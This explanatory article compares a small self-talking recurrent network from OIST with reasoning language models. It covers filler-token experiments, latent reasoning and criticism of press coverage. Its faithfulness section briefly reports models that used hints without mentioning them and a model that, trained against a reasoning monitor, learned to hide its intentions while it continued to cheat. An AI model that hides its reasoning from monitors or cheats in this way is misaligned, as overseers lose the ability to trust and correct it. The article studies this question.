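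A model that has learned the procedure imperfectly may get worse the longer it reasons. Sometimes errors add up, so an error of 0.01 per step comes to 1 after a hundred steps. In other cases each step multiplies the existing error, so an error of 0.01 that grows by 10% per step reaches about 138 after a hundred steps. When the practice problems contained few examples, adding supervised steps at first made long reasoning less accurate, then later made it stable. Takanami and Pehlevan saw similar behaviour in less simplified attention networks.

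If this carries over to counting, the OIST network might learn as much from a few long patterns as from many short ones. One-item patterns would be useless, because the network would never practise going from one number to the next.

Supervised text can also be a temporary support. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a training method that moves reasoning into the model's hidden activity in stages. At stage k, lists of numbers replace the first k written steps, and the model still has to write the rest. Vygotsky described private speech as similarly becoming silent, although here the trainers decide when each step disappears. The mumbling targets are not removed in stages like this.

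### How the two compare

| | OIST network | Reasoning language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A small set of pattern tasks | Huge amounts of text, then worked solutions and problems with rewarded answers |
| Where memory is kept | Memory modules and recurrent layers | The text so far, and stored activity for each token |
| Where the words come from | The researchers prescribe them | The model imitates text, and rewards then shape what it writes |
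| What is new at test | Patterns, or combinations of task and pattern | Problems in many subjects, some perhaps similar to training text |

OIST and Cohen don't give the network's size, but the 2021 robot gives a rough idea of it. If the robot's three movement layers are standard LSTM layers, they have about 1.4 million weights among their own units. DeepSeek V3, one of the models in Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), *Reading Between the Dots*, has 671 billion weights, almost half a million times as many.

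The difference in memory matters more for the comparison. The OIST network has to store a pattern before it can reverse it, whereas a language model reversing a list still has the list in its input while it writes the answer. Language models mainly need notes for intermediate results, such as 340 and 68. In the OIST researchers' explanation, memory modules hold the content and words provide the control, but one line of a chain of thought can do both, as when "Step 2: y = 33" stores a value and marks the model's place.

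The OIST network also has less need of words to work through steps in order, because it is recurrent and could in principle follow the shuffled cups without writing anything down. A transformer gets this ability by writing out the steps. Self-talk must therefore help the OIST network in some other way, perhaps by making it easier to learn to track its place in the pattern or by making that tracking more reliable.

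The small network has an advantage as an experiment because its designers made every training example and can be sure that a test pattern was not among them. With a model trained on a large part of the internet, it is much harder to rule out that the training data included a similar problem.

The OIST study did not test a language model, so it gives no evidence that self-talk would improve one further. A model that already writes pages of reasoning might gain nothing from also being taught to count. *MIRROR* (2025) applies ideas about inner speech directly to a language-model system. Its components, including a "Talker" and an "Inner Monologue Manager", share a running first-person account. The paper predicts that this will make the system more coherent than a third-person account would.

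In a draft essay, *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that a language model alone is a poor candidate for general intelligence, partly because it lacks lasting memories and stable goals. He would make it one part of a larger system, where it would coordinate modules for perception, memory and imagination as inner speech does in people. The OIST network is a small version of this system, with a language layer beside separate memory modules. But its layers learned a few prescribed words together, whereas the other modules in Buckner's system would have to learn to use the output of a model with a vast vocabulary, most of it irrelevant to the task.

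### Dots instead of words

Each extra token lets a transformer do more computation before it answers, so a chain of thought might help even if its words were meaningless. Pfau and colleagues tested this by replacing the words with dots, which researchers call filler tokens.

Pfau and colleagues' main task was 3SUM, in which a model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to a multiple of ten in every digit. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. They trained a small transformer, with 34 million weights, on ten million such problems. Half the training examples included written working that listed the sums of all the pairs, and the other half had dots instead.

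With lists of twelve three-digit items, the model got every test problem right when it had only dots between question and answer. Models trained to answer immediately got 66 per cent, close to guessing, even though they made five times as many passes through their training data. In a second task, matching pairs, the best scores were 79 per cent without intermediate tokens, 94 per cent with filler and 95 per cent with written working.

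The dots help because the model computes something at each one. It can add a pair of items at one dot, and the next layer can look for a third item that completes the sum. Twelve items form 66 pairs but 220 triples, so dividing the pairs among the dots makes the search much easier. The last token can then use the hidden activity at all the dots.

Learning to use the dots was difficult, however. A model trained on dots alone scored only about 71 per cent on lists of fourteen. Adding written working to the training helped when the model could compute the steps independently, as with the pair sums. When each step depended on an earlier result, the model failed to learn to use dots in eight out of nine training runs. This fits the theory, because a dot gives the model more room for parallel work but doesn't put a result back into its input.

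Commercial models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common tests. Several later models do, without special training. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 and another large open model, Kimi K2, problems with and without filler before the answer:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
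| Give the last letter of a name the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The effect isn't universal. A third large model, Qwen 3, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

One of the fillers was "1 2 3 4 5", which looks a lot like the OIST network's counting. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall one fact and add a number to it, counting, dots and the alphabet all raised its score from 54 per cent to about 72. Scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse. The numbers in the filler didn't refer to anything in the problem, whereas the OIST network's words presumably counted the items it had to remember. So the result shows that a count can help for reasons unrelated to counting, but it doesn't show that self-mumbling is just filler.

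An extra step could help a recurrent network even more than a filler dot helps a transformer, because each step starts from the finished result of the one before. This makes it more important to test the network with meaningless words, which the study did not do.

### Do the words reflect the computation?

A model that can do hidden work while it writes dots can also do it while it writes plausible sentences. Brauer and colleagues review experiments in which the chain of thought was often unfaithful, meaning that it didn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. In one, reasoning models relied on hints that researchers had put in the question, but in some settings mentioned them less than 20 per cent of the time. In another, a model trained strongly against a monitor that read its reasoning learned to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. But other evidence suggests that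 it is hard for models to evade a monitor when they need to write out the steps to do the task.

Brauer and colleagues looked for the computation in the models' hidden activity using a "logit lens", which translates activity partway through the network into the tokens it makes most likely. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations with dots in place of written reasoning, the intermediate values appeared across the dots. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. On this task, at least, the model wrote the steps in the order it worked them out.

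To test whether these values affected the answer, the researchers also transplanted the activity at the dots from one problem to another, using 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The transplant changed the answer 35 per cent of the time, and in 6 per cent of cases the model gave the other problem's answer. The hidden values therefore influenced the answer but rarely determined it alone.

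The same question applies to mumbling. Anyone can read the OIST network's words, because the researchers chose them, but this doesn't show that the words drive its behaviour. Training pushes the network to produce "three" at the right moment whether or not any other part of the network uses the word. The network could count perfectly while its recurrent layers used some other method to reverse the pattern.

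Changing one of the words partway through a task, as suggested earlier, would test this in much the same way as the transplants. The network's own errors could also provide evidence. If it output "two" twice and then produced the wrong item, the repeated word might have caused the mistake, although a single error elsewhere in the network could have caused both.

Even a count that drove the network's behaviour would reveal little about that behaviour. If the network produced "one, two, three" both when it repeated a pattern and when it reversed one, an observer could tell how far it had got, but not which task it was doing or what values it was using. A language model's chain of thought can contain much more of this information, but it can also mislead in more ways.

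### Press claims about the end of scaling

Some coverage presents the study as a turn away from large-scale training. Mammoth Times' *Beyond the Silence* calls it a "definitive shift" from a "Scaling Era" of massive data sets to a "Reasoning Era". The summary of Sandle (2026), *When AI talks to itself*, describes "a departure from purely data-driven approaches". Sandle's full article, which the University of Georgia reposted, is more cautious and suggests that such designs may complement large models. Similarly, Queißer calls the system a "complementary, lightweight alternative" in OIST's announcement.

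The study didn't compare small models that use self-talk with large models, so it can't show that the small ones could replace them. Reasoning didn't replace scale in the rest of the field either. Developers had been teaching very large models to reason for more than a year when the OIST paper appeared. Cohen suggests that the work could reduce the cost and energy needed to train large models, but the experiment covered only a few pattern tasks and, although it needed little data, didn't measure cost or energy.

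Mammoth Times also reports that the network corrected itself 92 per cent of the time and needed 45 per cent less training data. Neither figure is in OIST's announcement or Cohen's article. Mammoth Times links the first figure to a drastic reduction in large language models' "hallucinations", false statements presented as fact. The OIST network repeats and reverses patterns, so it makes no factual statements.

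The same article warns that people can't always read the mumbling, which would make deception harder to detect. The concern is reasonable for models that reason in hidden activity, but the researchers wrote the words that the model in this study was trained to mumble.
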